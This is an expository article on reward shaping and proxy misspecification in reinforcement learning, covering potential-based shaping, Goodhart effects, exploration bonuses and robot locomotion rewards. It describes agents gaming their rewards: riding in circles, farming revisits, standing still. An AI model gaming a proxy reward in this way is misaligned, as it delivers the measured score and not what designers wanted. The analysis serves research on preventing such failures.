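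Because of this safety, a designer who wants fewer falls, beyond what tracking already requires, cannot get them from a potential. Suppose the potential is 10 while the robot is upright and 0 once it has fallen, with γ = 0.99. Each upright step then earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, and a fall earns −10. A robot that stays up forever collects −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −10. A robot that falls gets the same discounted total, whether it falls at once or after an hour. The learner is penalized as soon as it falls, but the shaping does not make any policy more attractive than before.

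Many algorithms keep Q-values, which are running estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Shaping therefore amounts to a better first guess at the Q-values, which can prevent a learner failure but can't repair an optimum failure.

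The reward for reducing a biological drive is nearly of this form. With Φ = −D, where D is the drive, it splits into two parts:

$$D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}) = \big[D(h_t)-\gamma D(h_{t+1})\big] - (1-\gamma)\,D(h_{t+1})$$

The bracket is pure shaping, so it does not affect how policies rank. All the lasting incentive comes from the second part, which at γ = 0.99 subtracts 1% of the agent's remaining drive from the reward at every step. Keramati and Gutkin's proof needed discounting because the second part vanishes at γ = 1.

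Tracking rewards can also be potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two tracking rewards for legged locomotion: a direct one, which depends on how good the tracking is at each moment, and a potential-based one, which depends on how much the tracking improves. The potential-based reward guides learning without changing which policy is optimal, so if tracking is the true objective, another part of the reward has to specify it.

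### What happens when an episode ends

Most training uses episodes with a time limit, so the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original. In the falling example with a limit of 50 steps, the shaping total is −3.95 for a robot still upright at the end and −10 for one that has fallen. The shaping term was meant to be neutral, but it now gives the upright robot 6.05 more return.

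The standard repair, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. The upright robot then loses its 10 points on the last step and ends at −10 like the others. But the same paper notes that if the only real reward is for reaching a goal, every episode that misses the goal now has the same return, however close it came. Its own method deliberately leaves terminal potentials unchanged, which gives up the exact guarantee in exchange for more guidance.

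Another condition is that the potential stays fixed. Current systems often break this condition because they revise their value estimates and novelty measures throughout training, according to Bahrpeyma (2026) in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a proof by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) that potentials can change over time and still be safe. Other researchers have extended the method to curiosity bonuses.

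### The bicycle that rode in circles

The classic failure of a reward without this form comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In the usual account, which the study notes *reward shaping* (2021) repeat, the agent received a reward for progress towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. On a circle 10 metres across, at a reward of 1 per metre of progress, the agent gains 10 on the half of each lap that approaches the goal and loses nothing on the other half. Without discounting, it can farm unlimited reward by circling.

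Setting the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal removes the incentive to ride in circles. Without discounting, riding away subtracts the reward that riding closer added, so a complete lap adds up to zero. With discounting, every endless ride from the same starting point has the same shaping total. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based, and give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

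In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the extra reward in the bicycle story is instead for balancing. The agent may circle because it keeps collecting balance rewards, while turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be a viability term displacing the task, the same problem as STAND. The retellings differ on the cause, but neither reward has the potential form.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, the potential form is the only safe one if the designer knows nothing further about the environment. Any other addition makes some policy wrongly optimal in some environment. Such an addition can still be safe in a particular environment. For example, the survival term with its weight of 0.4 is not potential-based, but adding it alone leaves WALK the best of the three policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022)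 characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

### The angle between proxy and true reward

Unhackability treats a slightly wrong reward and a badly wrong one alike. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, replaces the yes or no with an angle. The paper starts from the same visit counts, under the name of occupancy measures:

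$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The earlier geometry of points and directions still applies, but with one coordinate for each state-action pair instead of one for each reward term. The points now form a polytope with many more dimensions, and the polytope of tracking, survival and novelty returns is a projection of it.

Some changes to a reward don't affect how it ranks policies, because they lie in directions along which the achievable points don't vary. Karwowski and colleagues remove those directions by projection and measure the angle between what is left of the two rewards. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Under the conditions above, the angle between a reward and its potential-based shaped version is therefore zero.

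The weights (1, 0.4, 0.5) give the same 33 degrees as before if the three terms are orthogonal and of equal size after projection:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.4^2+0.5^2}} = 0.84, \qquad \theta \approx 33^\circ$$

Real reward terms are seldom orthogonal and equal in size, so the weights alone do not determine how far a proxy is from the true reward. If the survival term has a cosine of 0.5 with tracking, because a fall lowers both, the angle between proxy and true reward shrinks to 27 degrees. If the cosine is −0.5, the angle grows to 37 degrees. If the survival term is ten times as large as the others, its weight of 0.4 acts like 4 and the angle is 76 degrees.

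The angle between the proxy and the true reward explains why the true return often rises before it falls. Suppose training always moves through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, that is the direction of the proxy itself, so the true return also rises if the angle is less than 90 degrees. Eventually training reaches a face that blocks further movement in that direction, and it continues along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may lead away from the true reward. In two dimensions, the true return falls along a face if the direction of travel is less than 90 degrees from the proxy and more than 90 degrees from the true reward. The range of such directions is exactly as wide as the angle between the two rewards, which is 33 degrees in the example.

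Because the walk always takes the steepest available route, each turn also reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance. As the direction of travel drifts further from the proxy's direction, the risk of moving against the true reward grows. This risk is therefore greatest late in training, when the proxy is rising slowly.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments: grids, cliffs where the agent may slip, trees, and random worlds of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and built ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. Each proxy is a weighted sum of the true reward and one unrelated term, much like a tracking reward with one added term. They increased the optimisation pressure in steps, from nearly random policies to nearly optimal ones. The true return rose and then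 dropped in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases.

That figure is weak evidence of how often a designer's reward would fail, because designers don't choose rewards at random and the figure counts any drop, however small. It is better evidence about what causes the drops. The experiments used value iteration, an exact planning method that uses a complete model of the environment, so the drops come from the reward rather than from poor exploration. Lower discount factors made them less severe.

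### Stopping early, and what it costs

If the drop comes late, one remedy is to stop before it. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Moving a small distance through the polytope at an angle φ to the proxy raises the proxy at a rate proportional to cos φ. As long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, every possible true reward is still rising. Beyond that, one of them may be falling. The boundary is where cos φ equals sin θ, which gives the rule of Karwowski and colleagues: stop when

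$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin\theta\;\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

where the last factor is the length of the projected proxy. At 33 degrees, sin θ is 0.54. The designer should stop as soon as the proxy improves at less than 54% of the rate it would have if training could move straight towards it.

The stopping rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. It loses reward because it stops training when a single candidate for the true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. Without the rule, a Goodhart drop occurred in about a fifth of cases, so a designer who can accept an occasional drop may do better not using it.

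The rule is also hard to apply to a real robot. The designer needs an estimate of the occupancy measure, which is hard to obtain and noisy in large environments, and a trustworthy upper limit on the angle θ. If the limit is too low, the rule can fail as badly as unrestricted training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by evaluating the true reward on some behaviour, for instance by expert judgement. That seems feasible for a walking robot with a measurable speed error, but much less so when the true objective includes moving naturally.

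### Rewards that leave something out

A weighted sum can also fail because of the terms it omits, not just the terms it adds. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies proxies that depend on only some of the attributes the true objective depends on. As Skalse and colleagues summarise the theorem, optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low if each attribute has decreasing marginal utility and opportunity costs increase.

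To illustrate the two assumptions, suppose a robot's true value is ln a + ln b, where a is tracking accuracy and b is joint life, but the proxy includes only a. The logarithm makes each further unit of a or b worth less than the last. The robot can reach any combination with a² + b² ≤ 100, so at the limit each further unit of accuracy requires giving up more joint life than the last.

| Stage | Accuracy a | Joint life b | True value |
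|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit reached | 9.95 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Nearly optimal for the proxy | 9.9999 | 0.045 | −0.80 |
| Best for the true objective | 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.91 |

At first the robot improves its accuracy without wearing its joints, and the true value rises. Once it reaches the limit, it can gain accuracy only by wearing out its joints, and the true value falls without bound as b approaches zero, which makes this an optimum failure.

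Both assumptions matter. If joint life had a constant value per unit, losing all of it would reduce total value by a fixed amount. Skalse and colleagues need neither assumption, but they prove only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, which is a much weaker result. Terms for survival and smoothness add attributes to the reward, but any attribute still missing competes with all the listed ones for the same motors and battery.

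### General theorems from 2025 and 2026

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how severe proxy failure gets, and under what conditions. It models the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, both random. Optimisation means keeping only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and raising m. The model has no policies or learner, so its closest practical analogue is picking the top scorer from a huge batch of candidates. In weak Goodhart, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum as m rises. In strong Goodhart, it sinks to its minimum. In benign Goodhart, the proxy stops being informative about the goal, but the goal keeps rising.

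If goal and discrepancy follow a joint bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among the selected cases grows as

$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With weights of (1, 0.4, 0.5) and independent terms of equal variance, a is 1, b is 0.41 and c is 0. Tracking then makes up about 71% of a very high total, which is the benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the goal always rises with the total if the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. Otherwise the coefficient can be negative. It is −0.25 with a survival weight of 2, no novelty term and a correlation of −0.75 between tracking and survival, so selecting for higher totals selects for worse tracking.

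Heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, are more dangerous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of strong Goodhart, the goal has a light tail, the discrepancy has a heavy one, and large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal value is low. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the discrepancy. With a tail parameter of 3, raising the score threshold tenfold cuts the average goal value by a factor of 100. A robot's reward would have a heavy tail if a rare exploit earned as much as thousands of ordinary steps.

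They also suggest, as future work, that combining several proxies for the same goal might help by averaging out their errors. But tracking, survival and novelty measure different things, so nothing makes their errors cancel in a weighted sum.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, return to omitted attributes with an economic model. An agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter λ sets how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's true weights. Wang and Huang prove that the uncovered dimensions never get more effort than they should and the overall result is worse than the best possible one. The theorem describes the agent's optimal allocation.

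Some distortion is inevitable under these assumptions, but it need not be catastrophic. For example, suppose tracking, staying upright and joint life matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, λ is one half, and the evaluation weights the first two correctly but omits joint life. Joint life then gets 11% of the effort instead of a third, but the true value falls by only 4%. If the agent followed the evaluation completely, joint life would get no effort and the loss would be 18%.

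Only the ratios between weights matter in a weighted sum, so one of Wang and Huang's corollaries is too strong. They claim that an evaluated dimension gets too much effort exactly when its evaluation weight exceeds its true weight. If the evaluation weights in the same example become 1.02 for tracking and 5 for staying upright, tracking is slightly overweighted but gets only 10% of the effort instead of a third, because staying upright takes nearly all of it.

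Even with a perfect reward, training a robot in simulation can cause proxy failure if the simulator is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' definition from rewards to world models. Two models are exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy is better than another in the first model but worse in the second. This is again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and restricting the robot to finitely many policies no longer guarantees an exception. A gait can therefore have the highest tracking return in the simulator and a poor one on the ground, even if the reward has no exploration or survival term. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the error stays below a chosen tolerance.

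In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment fully and maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the value of acting without any information and the typically much lower value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and does no harm, but an extremely capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.

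The main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about even the most attainable single outcome. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the arbitrary goal (including the allowance for variance), the first factor is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is then about 2.3 bits if p is close to 1, and about 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million.

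Whether a weighted sum is safe therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real task. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of each other. A legged robot in a simulator is far from meeting these conditions, because a speed error of 0.1 is nearly as good as one of 0.09 and the designer knows roughly what the robot can do.

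The main theorem concerns optimal policies. A second, more hopeful theorem covers limited optimisation. It shows that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy with some positive amount of optimisation pressure does better than uninformed behaviour, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in the actual environment. The theorem does not identify the proxy or the amount of pressure.

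## When does the exploration term displace the task?

An agent with an exploration bonus usually trains on a sum of two parts:

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r^{\text{bonus}}$$

Researchers call the first part the extrinsic reward and the second the intrinsic reward, and λ is the weight. The true objective is the task return alone. The bonus exists only to help the agent find good behaviour, so ideally it would not change which behaviour is best. Whether it does depends largely on how quickly the bonus fades.

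A constant bonus can outweigh the task, as the reward for staying upright did for the robot at the door. Suppose a goal twenty steps away earns 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. The goal is worth 0.83 at the start, and staying put for a constant bonus of b per step is worth 100λb. If λb exceeds 0.0083, less than a hundredth of the goal reward, the best policy is to ignore the goal.

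A fading bonus displaces the task only for a while, as with the wandering robot. If the bonus is 1/√N and λ is 0.1, staying in a new place is worth about 1.6 at first, twice as much as the goal. After roughly 75 visits, it is worth less than the goal.

Caron and colleagues describe the same sum as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its task return while collecting at least a minimum amount of exploration reward. If that minimum never falls, the agent has to keep giving up task return for exploration even after it has learned everything useful.

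### The noisy television

The noisy television, which keeps prediction error high forever, comes from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. With the television on, agents took far longer to learn to reach the goal. Counting visits instead of measuring prediction error doesn't automatically help, because almost every image of noise is new and the count for each raw image stays near 1.

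Caron and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns. The other comes from randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. An agent that starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees fifty heads in a hundred flips still gets one bit of surprise from the next flip, but only about 0.007 bits of information about the bias. A reward for surprise therefore keeps the agent flipping, while a reward for information soon gives it little reason to continue.

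Caron and colleagues prove that information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how the environment works. The agent usually can't compute its information gain exactly, so it needs an approximation, such as an ensemble of neural networks.

### Inspecting or playing

The television distracts an agent from its task. Viteri and colleagues show that an exploration bonus can also fail at exploration, even when the reward includes no task term.

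Their agent faces a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display off. Playing keeps the display on, but does not reveal whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit that depends on the agent's button press and a colour that depends on a fair coin toss. The agent already knows these rules, so it has nothing to learn from the display. It can hear the alarm whichever option it chooses.

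An agent that inspects loses nothing by it, since it could generate a realistic display history for itself by tossing coins. An agent that plays cannot generate the missing answer. Inspecting is therefore the better exploration, but several well-known rewards favour playing. The following figures are worked out from the definitions of the rewards:

| Reward | Agent that plays | Agent that inspects |
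|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 1,000 steps | about 110 | about 60 |
| Surprise, discounted total at γ = 0.99 | more than 50 bits | at most 3 bits |
| Empowerment, long-run average per step | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| Information gain, total over an endless run | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The count bonus is higher for playing because the display produces four different labels, while an inspecting agent sees the same label at nearly every step. Surprise is higher because the colour adds one unpredictable bit at every second step, indefinitely. Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choice of actions can influence a later observation, is higher because the agent can influence a display only while it is on. All three terms reward variety or control, neither of which provides information about the alarm.

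These are all optimum failures, and under the surprise reward the preference for playing holds at every discount factor below 1.

How much the playing agent loses depends on the measure. Viteri and colleagues use a worst-case measure, under which an agent that skipped inspection can do no better than a coin toss, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent. On average, the playing agent ends up knowing nearly as much as the inspecting one. The prior they use gives a 50% chance that the alarm never rings and makes each further delay half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, which take about 21 steps, the chance that it will still ring is only 0.1%.

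Their other examples don't have this escape, because an agent that makes the wrong choice never sees any evidence about the unknown fact. One example rewards the agent for spreading its visits evenly over states across many runs. Every optimal policy moves to a randomly chosen state, which reveals nothing about the unknown fact, and stays there without running the available test. Another example rewards varied actions and outcomes, and the best policies run the test only a third of the time.

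### Rewards that do favour inspection

Information gain makes inspection the best choice at every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1. Both choices eventually yield two bits, but inspection supplies one of them immediately. The agent becomes indifferent only when the run is endless and there is no discounting.

Viteri and colleagues also prove a more general positive result for an agent that gives some probability to each of finitely many possible worlds. If some policy can gather all the evidence that any other policy could, then the policies with the highest undiscounted information gain are exactly those that gather all of it. The same holds for a reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover rewards that add a task term, and it doesn't show whether an agent would learn the policies the reward favours.

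Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs can favor learning less. In one example, the agent can learn four yes-or-no facts at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. One candidate reward adds up how far the agent's probabilities move at each update. Learning all four facts at once moves them by 1.875, while each of the three separate updates moves them by 1, so the agent gets a larger total reward, 3, for learning only three facts. Information gain ranks the options correctly, giving 4 bits for all four facts and 3 bits for three.

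Viteri and colleagues then constructed a score that always rises when exploration improves, but no general algorithm can compute it. They compared short-horizon versions with the Brier reward on 22 small sets of possible worlds. One version left less error than the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. This support is modest because they designed the presentation and controls after seeing the cases, and there were no wins over the Brier reward in an earlier benchmark with a criterion fixed in advance.

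### Atari games

Exploration bonuses became known for their success on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent acting at random almost never scores. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports that bonuses help in that game, but cites a 2019 study by Taïga and colleagues that found they improved on occasional random actions in some Atari games and not in others.

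Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to reproduce the output of another network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the trained network's error, which is large on unfamiliar images. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 61 games, with and without the bonus. Across all the games, the bonus agent scored higher with a probability of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help.

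An exploration bonus can hurt performance, as it did in a small navigation task. The agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, which is at the top of the map. Red dots appear in new positions along the bottom corridor in every episode, so they keep producing bonuses. Over five runs, agents with the RND bonus earned less task reward on average than agents without it. Some agents without the bonus may also have failed to find the goal, which would explain why Chen and colleagues' method did slightly better than both.

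Chen and colleagues blame the biased sum, because the policy that maximizes it may not be the best one for the task. However, in the navigation task they describe an agent that stays in the corridor and never discovers the goal. If the goal were worth more than the dots under the combined reward, this would be a failure of the learner to maximize that reward. Neither this experiment nor the Atari scores separate the two causes.

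### One bonus under four task rewards

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) provide clearer evidence about causes in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, because they changed only the task reward. Their agent must cross a grid along an invisible path that changes every episode. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it must find the safe squares by trial and error and remember them. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

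They tested two bonuses that start afresh in each episode. E3B rewards every observation according to how different it is from the earlier ones in that episode. NovelD rewards only first visits that also increase long-term novelty. These are the success rates for RetNet, one of the memory networks they trained:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
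| Goal, minus 1/128 per step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Goal, plus a tiny reward for revisiting squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |
| Goal, plus 0.1 per step of progress | 75% | 61% | 78% |

In the second row, the bonus fixes a learner failure. Without it, the agents learned to avoid falls by staying on safe squares until time ran out. In the runs that Malegaonkar and colleagues checked, these agents never reached the goal in 20 million steps. With a bonus, agents first reached it within 10,000 steps.

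Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. That is true for an agent that already knows the path, but one that has to find it will sometimes fall. The returns show that the case is still a learner failure. Agents with another memory network, GatedDeltaNet, reached the goal in 63% of episodes when trained with E3B, with about seven falls each. Seven falls subtract only 0.05, so these agents earned far more task reward than the motionless ones, which earned zero.

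The bonus worked even when it was smaller than the penalty. NovelD's bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty per step, and it worked as well as E3B's, which averaged 2.6 times. The agent seems to have needed only to move around and find the goal, after which the goal reward could guide it.

In the third row, the agents without an exploration bonus farmed reward by revisiting squares, even though doing so forever would earn at most 0.16, much less than reaching the goal. Here the exploration term kept another term from displacing the task.

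In the last row, the task reward already guides the agent along the path. Adding E3B lowered average success across the five memory networks from 49% to 39%, while adding NovelD raised it slightly, to 51%. The size of the bonus may explain the difference. With the goal-only reward, E3B added about 0.02 per step, or a discounted total of about 2 over a full episode, which is twice the reward for reaching the goal. NovelD added about 0.2 in total. An agent that maximised the sum of the task reward and the E3B bonus could therefore gain by delaying the goal, although the experiment doesn't show that the trained agents did so.

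The bonus also helps only if the agent can use what it finds. An agent without memory reached the goal in 6% of episodes by wandering, and adding the E3B bonus reduced this to 0.2%.

### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Neither bonus is potential-based, so neither is guaranteed in general to leave the best policies unchanged. In one of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, though, the best policy does stay the same. The agent watches a sequence of ten symbols and then has to repeat it in reverse. Its actions don't affect what it sees, and the first mistake ends the episode, so it can see more and collect more E3B bonus only if it keeps answering correctly. Answering perfectly earns both the highest task return and the highest bonus, so it is the best policy at any positive bonus weight. NovelD adds nothing in this task because the screen stays constant while the agent answers.

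Malegaonkar and colleagues make the stronger claim, without proof, that the two returns rank all policies identically. This is probably not quite true. The E3B bonus shrinks when the same screen repeats, so the first few correct answers add more bonus than the last few. An agent that always gets five symbols right can therefore collect more bonus than one that gets all ten right slightly over half the time and none otherwise, even though the second has the higher task return. The two rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but the bonus still doesn't change which policy is optimal.

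In the experiments, the bonuses neither helped nor hurt much on this task, changing success by at most 8 percentage points. The agent has nothing to explore, and its only difficulty is remembering the sequence.

### Reducing the weight over time

If the exploration bonus matters mainly at the start, the designer can reduce its weight on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues found that a linear decay did better than a constant weight on Atari.

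However, both schedules and constant weights have to suit the game. Chen and colleagues tried several constant weights on a few games, and none helped consistently. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward improved results in *James Bond* but worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*.

A bonus meant to fade by itself may also persist because of how the designer scales it. Many implementations divide the bonus by its standard deviation to keep its size stable. If they compute that standard deviation from the latest batch of experience alone, the division scales shrinking prediction errors back up, and the bonus hardly fades.

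### A constraint on task return

Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight from the agent's results. It starts from a constraint. The agent should maximise the sum of task reward and bonus, but only among policies that earn the highest possible task return:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{task+bonus}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

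EIPO's constraint reverses the problem that Caron and colleagues describe, in which the agent maximises task return subject to an exploration requirement. Under EIPO, the bonus can only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task.

Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. It then turns the constraint into a price α, called a dual variable, and trains the first policy on

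$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{bonus}}$$

with the original weight λ already included in the bonus. If the first policy earns less task reward than the second, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns partly from the other's.

For the invented walking robot, with no survival term and a novelty weight of 0.8, the best policy is WANDER, which totals 42.3 against 35.6 for WALK. A second policy trained on tracking alone would learn to walk and earn about 20 points more tracking return than WANDER, so α would rise. Once α passes one third, the effective novelty weight falls below 0.60 and WALK becomes the best policy.

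On the 61 Atari games, EIPO with the RND bonus had a 0.65 probability of outscoring PPO without a bonus (interval 0.62 to 0.67), compared with 0.49 for plain RND. Its probability of outscoring the linear decay was 0.59. In most games α rose during training, which shifted the agent from exploring to collecting task reward. In *Carnival*, α fell towards the end and the score jumped, which could not have happened under a schedule that only reduces the bonus.

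A comparison method that kept the two policies similar but had no constraint did no better against plain PPO than an ordinary RND bonus with rescaled task rewards. This suggests EIPO's advantage comes from the constraint. The evidence for EIPO is weaker in games that need a lot of exploration. On the games where RND beats PPO, EIPO's average score relative to PPO was 436, against 385 for plain RND, but the confidence interval ran from 109 to 875. EIPO was also less consistent when Chen and colleagues tried it with a different bonus.

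The constraint protects only the task return that the second policy has found. If both policies stay in front of the television and earn no task reward, their returns are equal, so the constraint appears satisfied and α does not rise. This is hard to avoid, because an agent that has never found any task reward has no evidence that it should stop exploring.

### A different weight in each state

EIPO uses one weight for the whole environment at any time. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight depend on the state, so that an agent can keep exploring one room after it has finished with another. A small neural network outputs a multiplier between 0.1 and 2 for each state. The network is trained to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task return that follows, which raises the multiplier in states that tend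 to precede high task returns.

The experiments used a prediction-error bonus on five tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, with five runs per method. On four tasks, the learning curves rose faster and varied less with multipliers that changed during training than with constant weights. In the DoorKey task and in a task with two coloured doors, the multipliers had mostly fallen close to their minimum by the end of training, so the agent explored less as it learned the task.

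On the fifth task, a large empty room with a single goal, the method had no clear advantage. Until the agent finds the goal, its task return is zero however much bonus it collects, so the method has no correlation between the two to learn from and the multiplier stays near its starting value. Like EIPO, the method needs some task reward before it can adapt.

The comparison with constant weights of 0.1 to 2 may not be fair. The adaptive method also multiplies its bonus by 0.001. If the constant-weight agents did not do this, even the smallest constant weight gave a bonus at least fifty times as large as the adaptive one for the same prediction error. Part of the improvement could then come from the smaller bonus rather than from adaptation.

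Correlation with success also doesn't guarantee the right optimum. States that come before success get a larger bonus whether or not exploring them caused the success. The multiplier never falls below 0.1, so at least a tenth of the bonus remains.

### Cancelling the bonus by the end of the episode

Potential-based shaping guarantees the right optimum, but in the original form by Ng and colleagues, the potential depends only on the current state. Exploration bonuses don't fit this form because a visit bonus depends on where the agent has been. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to rewards that depend on more than the state and derives a boundary condition sufficient to preserve the best policies.

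The simplest way to satisfy such a condition is to give the agent its bonuses during the episode and subtract them all on the last step, adjusted for discounting. If the weighted bonuses are b₀, b₁ and so on, and the episode lasts T steps, the deduction is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t b_t$$

The discounted bonuses and the discounted deduction then sum to zero for every policy, so policies differ only in their task return. An agent that watched the television for the whole episode would earn no net bonus. The deduction also works for bonuses that never fade.

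The deduction can be large. A weighted bonus of 0.2 per step over 50 steps, at a discount factor of 0.99, gives a deduction of 12.9. If the agent reaches a goal worth 1 on the last step, its net reward for that step is almost -12. Failing episodes also end with a deduction, so the best policy doesn't change, but the agent may need a lot of experience to learn that reaching the goal is good.

Forbes and colleagues report that their method prevents agents from hacking the bonus and sometimes speeds up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the method into "plug-and-play" conversions that work for most current bonuses, and reports that these also prevent hacking and sometimes speed up training.

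That difference is expected, because a corrected bonus, like any potential-based shaping, can steer the agent only while it is learning, and it steers no better than the original bonus. In the alarm environment, a corrected surprise reward would still draw an untrained agent to the display first. But because every policy's corrected bonus adds up to zero, it would give the agent no lasting incentive to favour either playing or inspecting. A designer who wants the agent to inspect would have to make inspection useful for the task.

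## How do tracking and survival terms distort each other?

A designer can phase out an exploration bonus once the agent has learned the task, but a legged robot needs its tracking and survival terms throughout training. If the reward for staying upright is too large relative to the reward for walking, the best policy is to stand still. If penalties make the total reward for an average time step negative, the best policy may be to fall over at once and end the episode. Preventing one of these failures tends to make the other more likely.

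### What a motionless robot earns

When a robot stands still, its tracking error e equals the commanded speed. Under the bell-shaped tracking reward, or kernel, exp(−e²/σ²) with σ² = 0.25, standing still earns only 0.018 of the full reward when the command is 1 m/s, but 0.70 when it is 0.3 m/s.

Most robots also have a second kernel for turning rate. If the command is to walk straight ahead, a motionless robot has no turning error and collects that reward in full. Combining the two kernels with the weights that Sabatini and colleagues list gives these shares of the maximum tracking reward:

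| Robot | Weights (velocity, turning) | Standing still, command 1 m/s | Standing still, command 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged A1, Go1, Go2 | 1.5, 0.75 | 35% | 80% |
| Humanoid H1 | 1.0, 1.0 | 51% | 85% |
| Humanoid G1 | 1.0, 2.0 | 67% | 90% |

The G1 still gets two thirds of its tracking reward when it ignores a command to walk at 1 m/s, mostly because its turning reward has twice the weight of its velocity reward.

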